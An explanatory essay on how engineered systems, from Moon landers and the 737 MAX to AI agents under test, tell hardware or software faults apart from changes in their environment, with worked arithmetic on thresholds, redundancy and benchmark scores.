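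When a power failure darkens traffic signals, a fault in one system changes the environment of another. On 20 December 2025, a power failure at the utility PG&E blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Some cars still froze and caused traffic jams.

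The rule for a single dark signal was sensible, but the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation. Suppose twenty people can each answer two requests a minute. If sixty requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by twenty a minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting. This can happen even if each car is adequate on its own, so a test of one car at one dark junction would probably miss it. ISO 21448 covers communication with a back office where it can lead to a hazard, and its table lists the effects of outside infrastructure under both standards.

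Waymo promised a software update for the whole fleet. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, wanted regulators to also ask for "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". A company would need both standards to provide that proof, because an earthquake could knock out traffic signals, crack roads and damage some of the cars at the same time.

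## Whether a machine can tell an environment change from a fault

Engineers deciding whether a hazard belongs under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 can spend weeks on it and take the car apart, but the car has to tell a fault from an environment change in a fraction of a second, using only its own sensor readings. Lussier and colleagues conceded that the two are hard to tell apart in sensors and motors, and control engineers have worked out when it is impossible.

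### Faults and disturbances

Control engineers separate the two causes by definition. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a list from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) first published in a 1997 paper by Isermann and Ballé, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of at least one property of the system from its acceptable condition, and a disturbance as an unknown and uncontrolled input that acts on the system. The delivery robot's dead motor is therefore a fault and the low sun is a disturbance, and the Toulouse group would classify them in much the same way. The list uses "failure" only for a permanent loss of function, so a robot that stops only until sunset has had a "malfunction".

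These definitions work for someone who can inspect both the robot and the street, but the robot's software can't. Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, a course text from Linköping University, describe a machine on which commands, disturbances and faults all act at once. The diagnosis system receives only the commands and the sensor readings, and has to infer the disturbances and faults from them.

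Several explanations can fit the same readings even in a tiny system. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of a battery, a switch and a lamp, in which the switch can stick open, the switch can stick closed, or the lamp can break. If someone sets the switch to "open" and the lamp stays dark, there are five possible explanations: nothing is wrong, the switch is stuck open, the lamp is broken, the lamp is broken and the switch is stuck open, or the lamp is broken and the switch is stuck closed. If someone then sets the switch to "closed" and the lamp is still dark, this rules out only the possibility that nothing is wrong.

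### Residuals and thresholds

Diagnostic software often predicts what a sensor should read and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is called a residual:

r = y − ŷ,

where y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction. With a perfect sensor and a perfect model, r would stay at zero until something went wrong. Real sensors are noisy and models are inexact, so engineers choose a threshold and let the software raise an alarm only when the residual exceeds it. A low threshold produces false alarms, which occur when there is no fault. A high one produces missed alarms, when there is a fault but the software stays silent.

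Suppose a lunar lander's altimeter takes ten readings a second during a one-hour descent. Its noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the designers want to catch an error of 40 metres.

| Threshold | False alarms in a fault-free descent | Chance that one reading misses the 40-metre error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | About 1,640 | 2% |
| 30 m | About 97 | 16% |
| 50 m | About 0.02 | 84% |

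None of these thresholds is good, but averaging helps. If the noise in each reading is independent, the average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of only 2 metres. With a threshold of 20 metres, the software would then almost never raise a false alarm or miss the error, but averaging would add a delay of 2.5 seconds.

Averaging works on noise because noise cancels out over time, but the effect of a cliff does not cancel out. When the lander flies over the edge, the altimeter reading jumps and stays high, just as it would if the altimeter had developed a large constant error. A different threshold would not distinguish the cliff from the fault, because the residual is the same in both cases.

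### When separation is possible

The software needs another measurement that the two causes affect differently. The delivery robot in the earlier control example slowed from 0.90 to 0.82 metres per second, either because wet sand had doubled the drag or because its motors had lost half their strength. The software can't tell which from the speed alone. But suppose a sensor also measures how hard the wheels push. It would read 9.0 newtons normally, 16.4 on the sand and 8.2 with the weak motors. The changes in speed and force would be (−0.08, +7.4) for the sand and (−0.08, −0.8) for the motors, which are easy to tell apart.

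The pattern that a cause leaves across all the residuals is its signature. In the simplest linear case, if a disturbance of size d has the signature D and a fault of size f has the signature F, the list of residuals is

r = dD + fF.

A check multiplies each residual by a chosen weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as w·r. To ignore the disturbance and still detect the fault, it must satisfy

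w·D = 0 and w·F ≠ 0.

With several disturbances, the check has to give zero for each of them. Suitable weights exist exactly when F is not a combination of the disturbances' signatures. If F = 2D₁ + 3D₂, for example, any check that gives zero for both D₁ and D₂ also gives 2 × 0 + 3 × 0 = 0 for the fault.

Nyberg and Frisk derive the same pair of conditions for machines whose state changes over time. They call removing a disturbance's effect from a check "decoupling", and warn that perfect decoupling requires very good models and that engineers can usually decouple only a few disturbances. With three residuals, for example, a check that had to ignore three independent disturbances could not detect anything.

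### One altimeter or two

Suppose the lander has one altimeter and an inertial estimate of its altitude, which it calculates by adding up its measured accelerations from a known starting point. The estimate does not depend on the shape of the ground below. If the ground drops by 1 kilometre, the altimeter reads 1 kilometre more and the estimate does not change, so the signature is (1, 0). If the altimeter has a fault and reads 1 kilometre too high, the signature is also (1, 0), so no check can tell the drop in the ground from the fault.

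A second altimeter solves this. The cliff now has the signature (1, 1, 0), because both altimeters detect it, while an error in the first altimeter has the signature (1, 0, 0). Applying the weights (1, −1, 0) subtracts the second altimeter's reading from the first. The result is 0 for a cliff of any height and 1 for the fault.

Comparing the altimeters shows that one is wrong, but not which one. The readings (1, 0, 0) could also come from a real cliff that the second altimeter failed to register. A third altimeter would show which one is wrong, and Nyberg and Frisk note that triple sensors are common in safety-critical equipment. But three altimeters of the same type can share a design mistake, and would then agree on a cliff that wasn't there. The lander also can't distinguish a cliff from a drifting inertial estimate by comparing altimeters, since in both cases the altimeters agree with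 one another and disagree with the estimate.

Designers who can't add more sensors can instead check how the residuals change over time. If the altimeter sticks at one value, its error grows as the lander descends, so over three seconds the residuals might be (1, 2, 3). A single cliff gives (1, 1, 1). But ground that sloped steadily away beneath the lander could also give (1, 2, 3), so this check works only if the designers can rule out such a slope, which means relying on an assumption about the environment instead of on more sensors.

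A map can also help. A disturbance is by definition an unknown input, so a cliff on the map is no longer a disturbance. The software can include the cliff in its prediction, so the residual stays near zero as the lander crosses the edge.

Some machines can also run an experiment, which Nyberg and Frisk call active diagnosis. The delivery robot can turn its camera away from the sun, and if the picture returns, the camera is probably fine. But an experiment isn't always possible. For example, a lander short of fuel can't fly back over a cliff to check.

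### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in almost exactly this way on 26 April 2023 (Japanese time). According to ispace (2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres. On the way to its landing site it crossed a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude rose sharply.

The measured altitude now differed from the lander's own estimate by more than the designers had expected. The software had a filter to reject altitude measurements far from the estimate, so it treated the jump as a sensor error and ignored the altimeter from then on. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, from the company's briefing, that the altimeter had been right.

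The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. The rim accounts for about 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error, and ispace did not explain the other 2 in its announcement.

ispace calls the filter "a robust measure to maintain stable operation" in case of a hardware problem such as a wrong altitude reading. In the Toulouse vocabulary that is fault tolerance, and it made the lander less robust. Avizienis and colleagues could instead call the filter's design a development fault, and ispace does attribute the loss to the software. The guidance software of Ariane 501, a European rocket lost in 1996, had similarly responded to an unexpectedly large but genuine value as if hardware had failed.

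The filter was a reasonable idea, but it suits only some routes. When two causes would produce the same reading, that reading can't change the odds between them, so the best guess is whichever was more likely beforehand. Suppose the chance of a kilometre-sized altimeter error during a descent is 1 in 1,000. If the route crosses a plain, the chance of meeting a 3-kilometre cliff might be 1 in 100,000. A sudden jump is then 100 times more likely to come from the altimeter than from the ground, and it makes sense to reject the reading. If the route crosses a crater rim, the cliff is practically certain and the jump is about 1,000 times more likely to be real, so using the same filter would be disastrous.

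ispace had changed the route. The earlier landing site was in the plains of Lacus Somniorum, and Mehta writes that the company tested that landing extensively. It settled on the new site, in Atlas crater, only a month before the launch in December 2022, long after the critical design review of February 2021. ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the way to the new site. Since the simulations used real terrain data, the rim did not have to be an unknown input.

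Removing the filter would have left the lander exposed to real altimeter faults, which do occur. In June 2025 the company's second lander also hit the Moon too fast, because its laser rangefinder delivered valid measurements too late for it to slow down. ispace (2025) traced the loss to the rangefinder's hardware, ruled out the landing software, and found no sign that the rangefinder had been installed at the wrong angle.

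The remaining explanations were that the rangefinder had deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Deterioration would be a fault that arose in operation. A rangefinder that worked as built but was too weak for the task would be closer to what ISO 21448 calls a performance insufficiency. ispace still left both possibilities open after analysing the flight data for 18 days, which suggests that a lander could work out little about the cause in the last minute of a descent.

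### A bad vane on the Boeing 737 MAX

The reverse mistake is to treat a sensor fault as a real condition. This mistake contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

The aircraft has a vane on each side of the fuselage to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. The new engines made the controls feel lighter at high angles than the rules allow, so Boeing had added a function called MCAS that moved the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down at those angles. MCAS acted on the reading from only one vane.

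*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 document from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, gives the vane readings from the preliminary accident reports. On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right one's. In both cases MCAS responded as if the aircraft were near a stall. When the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in about the last six minutes.

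Boeing could have prevented the confusion with sensors that the aircraft already carried. A real high angle of attack has the signature (1, 1) across the two vanes and a fault in the left vane has (1, 0), so subtracting one vane's reading from the other's distinguishes them. A review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020) describes a redesign that does this. If the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.

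The threshold of 5.5 degrees is a compromise between false and missed alarms. Boeing based it on sensor tolerances and the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. On the accident flights, the vane readings differed by far more. The cockpit displays had a warning for differing vane readings, but contrary to Boeing's intention, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

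To activate, the redesigned MCAS also requires the measured angle to rise from low to high after the flaps are up, so a vane stuck at a high angle since take-off cannot trigger it.

Some vane faults can be detected without comparing the two vanes' readings. If the electrical circuit breaks, the signal-processing unit stops marking the signal as valid. But a vane bent by a bird, or miscalibrated by a workshop as the Lion Air aircraft's was, still sends a plausible reading. According to the FAA, MCAS continues to work with the other vane after a circuit fault, because the software can identify the bad reading. When two apparently valid readings disagree, it can't identify the bad one, so it disables MCAS.

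Boeing had relied on the pilots to deal with an unwanted MCAS command. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the bad vane that could cause this in flight. The NTSB points out that the test pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects. On the accident flights, a single bad sensor looked like several problems at once, because the control column shook to warn of a stall and alerts reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight had faced the same 20-degree difference and landed safely after disconnecting the automatic trim, so pilots could work out what to do, but not reliably.

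### Unfamiliar pictures

Altitude is easy to predict, but engineers have no equation that predicts the next image of a street. For camera software based on neural networks, they can instead use an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how much a new image differs from the training images. The score serves as a residual, but like a single altimeter, it can't distinguish a change in the environment from a fault in the sensor, because low sun, snow, a cracked lens and a loose cable can all raise it.

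The error rates of such a detector can also be misleading. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and only 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of the images it flags are unfamiliar.

Identifying the cause of an alarm introduces further errors. Suppose a second program receives only genuine alarms, nine-tenths of them caused by changes in the street and one-tenth by camera faults, and identifies the right cause 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 alarms, it correctly reports 90 camera faults but also attributes 90 street changes to the camera. Half of its fault reports are wrong, so if a company replaced a camera after each report, half of the cameras it discarded would still work.

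More training might improve both programs, but evidence that looks different for a fault than for an environment change would probably help more. A crack or a spot of mud stays at the same place in the image while the robot moves, whereas the sun moves across the image when the robot turns. Checking for this movement doesn't help with every fault, since a failing image sensor can turn the whole picture white.

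The company can also compare robots with one another, as a lander compares altimeters. If every robot heading west loses its picture at the same time, the sun is a better explanation than a dozen broken cameras. A faulty software update could also affect the whole fleet at once, so the company would want to check whether the robots heading east had lost their pictures too.

### Acting without knowing the cause

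A machine doesn't need to identify the cause if the same action is safe either way. A delivery robot that can't tell pavement from road can usually stop, whether its camera is broken or only dazzled. The lander has no action that is safe in both cases. If its altimeter reading suddenly jumps by 3 kilometres, it has to rely on either the altimeter or its own estimate of its altitude.

| | The ground really is 3 km lower | The altimeter reads 3 km too high |
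|---|---|---|
| Follow the altimeter | Lands normally | Brakes too late and crashes |
| Follow the estimate | Stops 3 km up, runs out of fuel and falls | Lands normally |

Descending slowly enough to be safe in both cases would take too much fuel. At 1 metre per second, a descent of 5 kilometres lasts 83 minutes, and the engine has to support the lander against gravity throughout. This takes as much fuel as changing the lander's speed by 8.1 kilometres per second, almost five times the speed of a low lunar orbit.

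However, Hakuto-R could have used the lack of a touchdown as evidence that its altitude estimate was wrong. If the estimate had been right, the lander's legs would have touched the ground at about the time the estimate reached zero. When they didn't, the altimeter became more credible than the estimate, and software that had kept the rejected readings could have gone back to them. The lander would still have needed enough fuel for a second landing, which it might not have had. Even after a free fall, which uses the least fuel, it would have had to brake from about 127 metres per second.

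Another way to manage without a diagnosis is to limit the damage that a wrong one can do, as on the 737 MAX. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the aircraft rarely enters the conditions in which it needs MCAS. According to the FAA, other limits apply even if the software fails to notice a bad vane. MCAS can act only once each time the measured angle becomes high, and it can move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees. A further limit ensures that the pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the control column alone. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter similarly survived a navigation error on Mars in 2021 because its controller could tolerate large errors without becoming unstable.

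Stopping the robot only postpones the diagnosis, because the delivery company still has to decide before the next evening whether to replace the camera. Staff can usually find out whether the camera is faulty by pointing it at a test chart in steady light at the depot. However, a camera with a cable that comes loose only on cobblestones would pass this test, and the company might then wrongly attribute the failure to sunlight.

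## Whether the same designs and tests serve both

A delivery company that can't tell whether the sun or a bad cable stopped its robot might prefer a remedy that works against both. The obvious one is a second camera, but it helps less the more often both cameras fail for the same reason.

Suppose each camera fails on a given trip with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both cameras. The chance of losing both is then about

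P = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The term βp covers the shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With three identical cameras the square becomes a cube, but βp stays the same. For p = 0.001, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two cameras fail | All of three cameras fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 per cent | 0.000011 | 0.00001 |
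| 10 per cent | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| All | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the cameras share a tenth of their failures, adding a second camera cuts the risk by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, and adding a third barely reduces it further.

A loose cable usually disables only one camera, so β, the share of failures that affect both cameras, is small for most breakdowns. It is close to 1 for low sun. Suppose a camera breaks down on 1 trip in 1,000 and bad light blinds it on another 2, and that a tenth of the breakdowns and all of the blinding affect both cameras. A single camera then fails on 3 trips in 1,000, and an identical pair fails on 2.1. Doubling the number of cameras therefore prevents less than a third of the stops.

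It could buy a laser scanner instead. Suppose the scanner also fails on 3 trips in 1,000, but mostly in different conditions from the camera, so that conditions such as thick fog make both sensors fail on only 0.2 trips in 1,000. If all other failures are independent, the robot loses both sensors on about 0.21 trips in 1,000, a tenth as often as with two cameras. Two different sensors can therefore protect the robot against both breakdowns and bad light.

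Designs that protect a system against both faults and changes in the environment protect it less when the two occur together, as when a vehicle loses a brake circuit on wet leaves. If a robot depends on its scanner alone at sunset, a scanner breakdown that would be harmless at noon will stop it.

### Ariane 501 and its identical backup

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, took off on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. They had the same hardware and software, and one ran as a backup for the other. Both shut down about 30 seconds after lift-off.

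The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the shutdown to a program in each unit that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, where the number had never grown that large, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The conversion failed in the backup unit first and in the active unit 72 milliseconds later. The main computer then used diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. The program that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

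If the system is one inertial unit, the new trajectory was an environment change, because the unit worked as built but its designers hadn't assumed the rocket would move that way. There was a development fault if the system is the whole rocket, which is closer to the board's conclusion that the specification and design were wrong. In both descriptions, redundancy failed because two identical programs received nearly identical numbers, so β was 1.

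The shutdown was a fault-tolerance measure. When a unit detected an error, it stopped so that the other could take over. This makes sense if errors come from random hardware failures and the other unit is probably healthy. The board suggested that the units could instead have kept supplying their best estimates.

A backup written by another team might have saved the rocket. The programmers had protected only four of seven risky conversions, and a different team might have protected the one that failed. But the requirements for the units did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, so that team would have lacked this information too.

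A failed unit and a new trajectory also needed different tests. An engineer who switched off one working unit on the ground would have seen the other take over without trouble. The board concluded that a ground test with the simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the problem.

### Two flights on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter survived one bad navigation estimate on Mars, but another ended its last flight. It measured its movement by photographing the ground about 30 times a second and tracking how features shifted between pictures.

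On the Mars helicopter Ingenuity's flight 6, in May 2021, one picture went missing about 54 seconds after take-off. Every later picture then had the wrong timestamp, so the software kept correcting for movements that hadn't happened, and the helicopter rocked back and forth by more than 20 degrees at times. It still landed within about 5 metres of its target. NASA credited the controller's large stability margin and a decision to ignore the camera during the last part of a landing.

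On flight 72, in January 2024, no picture was missing, but the helicopter was over rippled sand with very few features to track. NASA's investigators thought it most likely that the helicopter came down with too much sideways speed and hit the slope of a ripple, and that the sudden tilt snapped its rotor blades.

The lost picture, which was a fault, and the bare sand, which was an environment change, both gave the controller a wrong estimate of the helicopter's movement. The same safeguards probably helped a little on flight 72, but a controller that tolerates errors in flight can't remove sideways speed it can't measure. Ignoring the camera at the end also works only if the estimate is still fairly good at that point.

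A second navigation camera might have made up for the missing picture on one flight, but on the other it would have photographed the same sand. A radar that measures speed directly could in principle have helped on both flights, but a 1.8-kilogram helicopter could hardly have carried the extra weight. These are only two flights, over different ground and almost three years apart, so they are more useful as examples of the problem than as a measure of it.

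### A faulty planner with a sound partner

The Toulouse laboratory that distinguished robustness from fault tolerance in 2004 later ran experiments involving both. Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007) proposed giving a robot two differently written planning models, so that a mistake in one would not necessarily ruin the mission. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, summarises the results.

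The robot was a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, contact an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. One of its models described positions with coordinates, and the other used named places. A simple coordinating program requested a plan from one planner. If that planner took too long, or if its plan failed during execution, the program switched to the other planner. It stopped only when both had failed in a row from the same starting situation.

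The researchers then introduced 28 different mutations, small deliberate mistakes, into the coordinate model. They compared a rover with only this model to a rover with both models. They ran each mutation 48 times, using four worlds with increasingly awkward obstacles, four missions of increasing difficulty, and three repetitions of each combination. At about 20 minutes a run, 28 mutations take almost 450 hours. A mission counted as failed if the rover missed even one goal.

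With two models, the proportion of failed missions fell by 41 per cent in the three easier worlds, but only by 29 per cent when the average included the hardest world. That world was filled with long thin obstacles, and even a planner without injected faults often found no solution there. The environment therefore limited how much fault tolerance could reduce failures. A team that tested only in the hardest world might have concluded that a second planner was hardly worth adding.

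The faulty pair also did worse than a single sound model. Powell and colleagues explain that the rover discovered a bad plan only by carrying it out, and by then it might have permanently missed a communication window. They expected that checking each plan before execution would help.

The experiment favours the two-model design because the mutations went into only one model, so no injected mistake could affect both. Real design mistakes can affect both models, and Powell and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, name correlated faults as a primary cause of failure in systems that run several versions of a program and vote on the result. The improvement of 41 per cent is therefore closer to a best case than to a prediction of how the design would perform in practice.

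The coordinating program does not need to identify why a plan failed. It returns planners that have failed to the list of candidates, because a correct plan can fail when the rover meets an unexpected obstacle. The mechanism built for design faults therefore also responds to environment changes. This further weakens the 2004 paper's argument that designers must know which kind of trouble they face before they choose their tools.

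### What variety protects against

Using different designs protects only the parts of the system that differ. The flight computers that control the pitch of an Airbus A320 run four different programs on two types of computer from different manufacturers. Each computer has two lanes with different programs, and it cuts off its own output if they disagree. But both lanes receive the same inputs. A programming mistake in one lane will usually make the lanes disagree, but a misleading reading may lead both to the same wrong answer. Likewise, different programs would all have gone wrong on the wet runway at Warsaw if every team had shared the assumption about turning wheels.

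Variety is expensive too. Powell and colleagues cite one real system in which it added 42 to 71 per cent to the cost of the work from functional specification to system test.

Diverse redundancy can also protect against hostile surroundings. Powell and colleagues describe a laptop for aircraft maintenance that runs the same application on different operating systems at once and compares the outputs before anything reaches the aircraft. An attack that exploits a flaw in one operating system should then produce a disagreement, whereas it would compromise every copy if they all ran on the same system.

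It takes less work to vary the data and leave the program unchanged. Some software faults cause trouble only for rare combinations of input values, so a slightly different input may avoid them. The delivery robot could roll back 20 centimetres, turn a few degrees and take another picture. This might avoid a bug that only the exact earlier picture triggered, and it might also move the sun out of the lens. Few other techniques work against both software faults and changes in the environment with so little effort.

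### Parts that fail badly

The arithmetic of spare parts applies only if a failed part doesn't hinder the working ones. In Bjerknes and Winfield's swarms, robots with dead motors held the others back. Suppose a swarm can drag one such robot along but not two, and each robot has a 2 per cent chance of losing its motors during a mission. A swarm of ten has a 98 per cent chance of having no more than one such failure, but a swarm of forty has only an 81 per cent chance.

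The swarm's designers could add a rule that robots ignore any neighbour that has stopped moving. This would deal with dead motors, but it would also make the swarm abandon healthy robots briefly held up by a fallen branch. A remedy for a fault can thus make the swarm worse at coping with its surroundings, as Hakuto-R's filter against altimeter errors did when the lander passed over a sudden drop in the ground.

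A smaller-scale version of the same question is whether training a neural network against disturbed pictures also protects it against flipped bits in memory. Local robustness concerns small changes to the picture, whereas a cosmic ray that flips a bit changes the network itself.

A small example shows why it need not. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies 100 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, by weights of 0.05 and adds up the results. If a disturbance changes every pixel by at most 0.03, the sum changes by at most

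100 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15.

Suppose the memory stores each weight as a whole number of hundredths between −128 and 127, so that 0.05 is stored as 5. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123 and the weight into −1.23. For a pixel of medium brightness, 0.5, this changes the sum by 0.64, more than four times the worst effect of the disturbed picture. Flipping the lowest bit instead turns 5 into 4 and changes the sum by 0.005.

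A network that has learned to tolerate a change of 0.15 may therefore survive many flips of low bits, but it has no particular protection against a flip in a top bit. Error-correcting memory can handle both kinds of flip, but it doesn't help with rain on the lens. The reinforcement-learning policies are consistent with faults and environmental changes needing separate protection, since the researchers had to include both dead motors and rough ground in the training.

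### Three tests of AI agents

Testers can compare the two causes more systematically in AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs (tools). Testers can make a tool break or reformat its output at will. Three recent evaluations do this, but they distinguish faults from environment changes in different ways.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* separates "fault robustness" from "environment robustness". Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025) separates "fault tolerance" from robustness to changes in how a user words the task. But in *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inject faults into tools and call what this measures "environmental robustness".

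| What happens | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | Gupta | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool does not answer in time | Fault | Fault | Environmental fault |
| A tool renames the fields in its replies | Environment change | Fault ("schema drift") | Not on the list |
| The user writes a date in another format | Environment change | Task perturbation | Not on the list |
| A reply omits data without warning | Fault | Fault | Environmental fault |

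The second row shows the clearest disagreement. If an airline's booking system starts sending "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", nothing has broken at the airline, and the agent works as built. This is an environment change under the definitions used for robots in Toulouse. Gupta lists it as a fault and gives its source as a mismatch between software versions. That is also reasonable, since somebody presumably should have warned the system's users. But an agent that handles renamed fields well would get credit for robustness in one evaluation and for fault tolerance in the other.

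### Scores near the ceiling

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests 15 models on 165 GAIA questions that require web searches and other tools, and on 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. The fault score is a model's accuracy with injected faults divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The environment score is calculated the same way, but with changes to formats and names instead of injected faults. Most models scored close to 1 on both.

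For faults, this may reflect the test more than the models. The test software disturbs 20 per cent of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then automatically retries each disturbed call up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.105) would reach the agent as failures. In a task with ten calls, the agent would have a four-in-five chance of never encountering one.

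The environment changes were mild as well. When an agent used a renamed parameter, the test software changed it back to the original name before running the tool. The paper acknowledges that its changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in use, and it leaves out cases such as a new version of a whole interface.

Rewording the instructions did more damage. GPT-4o rewrote each task the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, fragments and small typing errors. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The paper's explanation is that an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misreading can't lead it far off course, whereas a web search that starts in the wrong direction can keep going.

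The user is outside the agent's boundary, so a reworded request is an environment change, just as a renamed field is. A buyer therefore cannot use a high score for "environment robustness" to predict how an agent will cope with a different change in its environment, and seems unlikely to learn much from it about how the agent handles faults.

### Eighty runs per fault

Gupta's evaluation combines reworded requests and faults in the same runs, but it covers only 20 tasks and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Rewording the requests and adding distracting details lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent.

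The effect of faults is less clear. One chart shows a loss of 7.5 points for ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and action, and 10 points for Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. In separate runs at the same nominal fault level, however, the success rate was 96.25 per cent, almost the same as the 96.9 per cent baseline. The losses in the chart are also identical to those that rewording caused in the same two designs, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. These figures are too doubtful to show whether faults or rewording does more harm.

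Gupta reports that rate limits, where a tool temporarily refuses further requests, were the most damaging single fault, with a success rate of 93.75 per cent. Each type of fault had 80 runs, so the difference from the mixed faults is two runs.

### Faults without an error message

Hu and colleagues tested agents on 382 professional tasks, such as delivery routing and emergency triage, in which another language model simulated the tools. For nine models, they added two types of fault. Explicit faults produce an error message. Silent faults produce a reply that looks normal but is incomplete or out of date, such as a list with only its first two items. Every fault was temporary, and by default each task had two faults, each lasting two calls.

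The average success rate was 67.5 per cent without faults, 62.6 per cent with explicit faults, 53.4 per cent with silent faults and 54.4 per cent with a mixture of the two. Silent faults were the hardest on average, but five of the nine models did worse with the mixture than with silent faults alone, some only slightly.

Silent faults are probably hard to handle for the same reason the cliff was a problem for Hakuto-R, because a fault and a real feature of the environment can produce the same data. A truncated list of two free hotel rooms looks the same as a complete list from a hotel with only two free rooms. An error message would reveal the fault, but without one the agent can ask again, which is a simple form of active diagnosis. The list will grow if the fault was temporary and stay the same if the hotel is nearly full.

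### Does one skill predict the other?

The results of Hu and colleagues also allow a rough check on whether an agent that copes with one kind of trouble copes with another. Dividing each model's score under faults by its clean score gives the share of its performance that it kept. Six of the nine models show the range:

| Model | Clean success rate | Kept with explicit faults | Kept with silent faults |
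|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 95% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 101% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 86% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 98% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 78% | 63% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 98% | 87% |

Explicit faults had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance, but silent ones reduced it by nearly a third. DeepSeek V3.2 lost more than Claude to explicit faults and less to silent ones. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest clean score but tied for the best robustness score, so general ability doesn't reliably predict robustness either.

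Across all nine models, the correlation between the two shares is about 0.67. Without Kimi K2.5, which did worst on both, it drops to about 0.35. Both correlations may be too high, because the two shares are divided by the same clean score. They also compare only two types of fault. Comparing faults with environment changes would ideally use the 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, but nearly all of them score close to 1 on both, so the differences are too small to tell which models are better at either.

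Gupta's results are weak evidence that agents that handle reworded requests better also recover better from faults. ReAct's performance fell less than Reflexion's when the requests were reworded, and ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52. But this comparison covers only two designs.

One reason to expect a weak connection is that retrying only helps with temporary problems. It recovers from every fault that Hu and colleagues inject, because all of them are temporary, but not from a renamed field, which keeps its new name. An agent that retries well could therefore fail on a new format, and one that reads any format easily might give up at the first timeout. A capable model may well handle both problems, but a buyer who needs both abilities should ask for results on both.

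The tools used in such tests can also be faulty. When Hu and colleagues replaced their usual simulator with GPT-5.2, the average success rate of eight agents fell from 67.9 to 29.3 per cent. In one triage task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms in an emergency department. The agent sensibly put a patient in one of them and failed the task, because the marking scheme required a room that another patient had just left. The score doesn't show whether the agent or its simulated surroundings caused the failure.

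None of the three evaluations tests for the opposite mistake, treating a real change as a fault. Every short list in the silent-fault test is an error that the agent should question. An agent that asked again after every short list would score well on this test, but in real use it would waste time and money whenever a hotel really was nearly full, and it might reject a correct answer. A fairer test would mix truncated lists with complete lists that are short, and count both the errors the agent missed and the correct replies it rejected.
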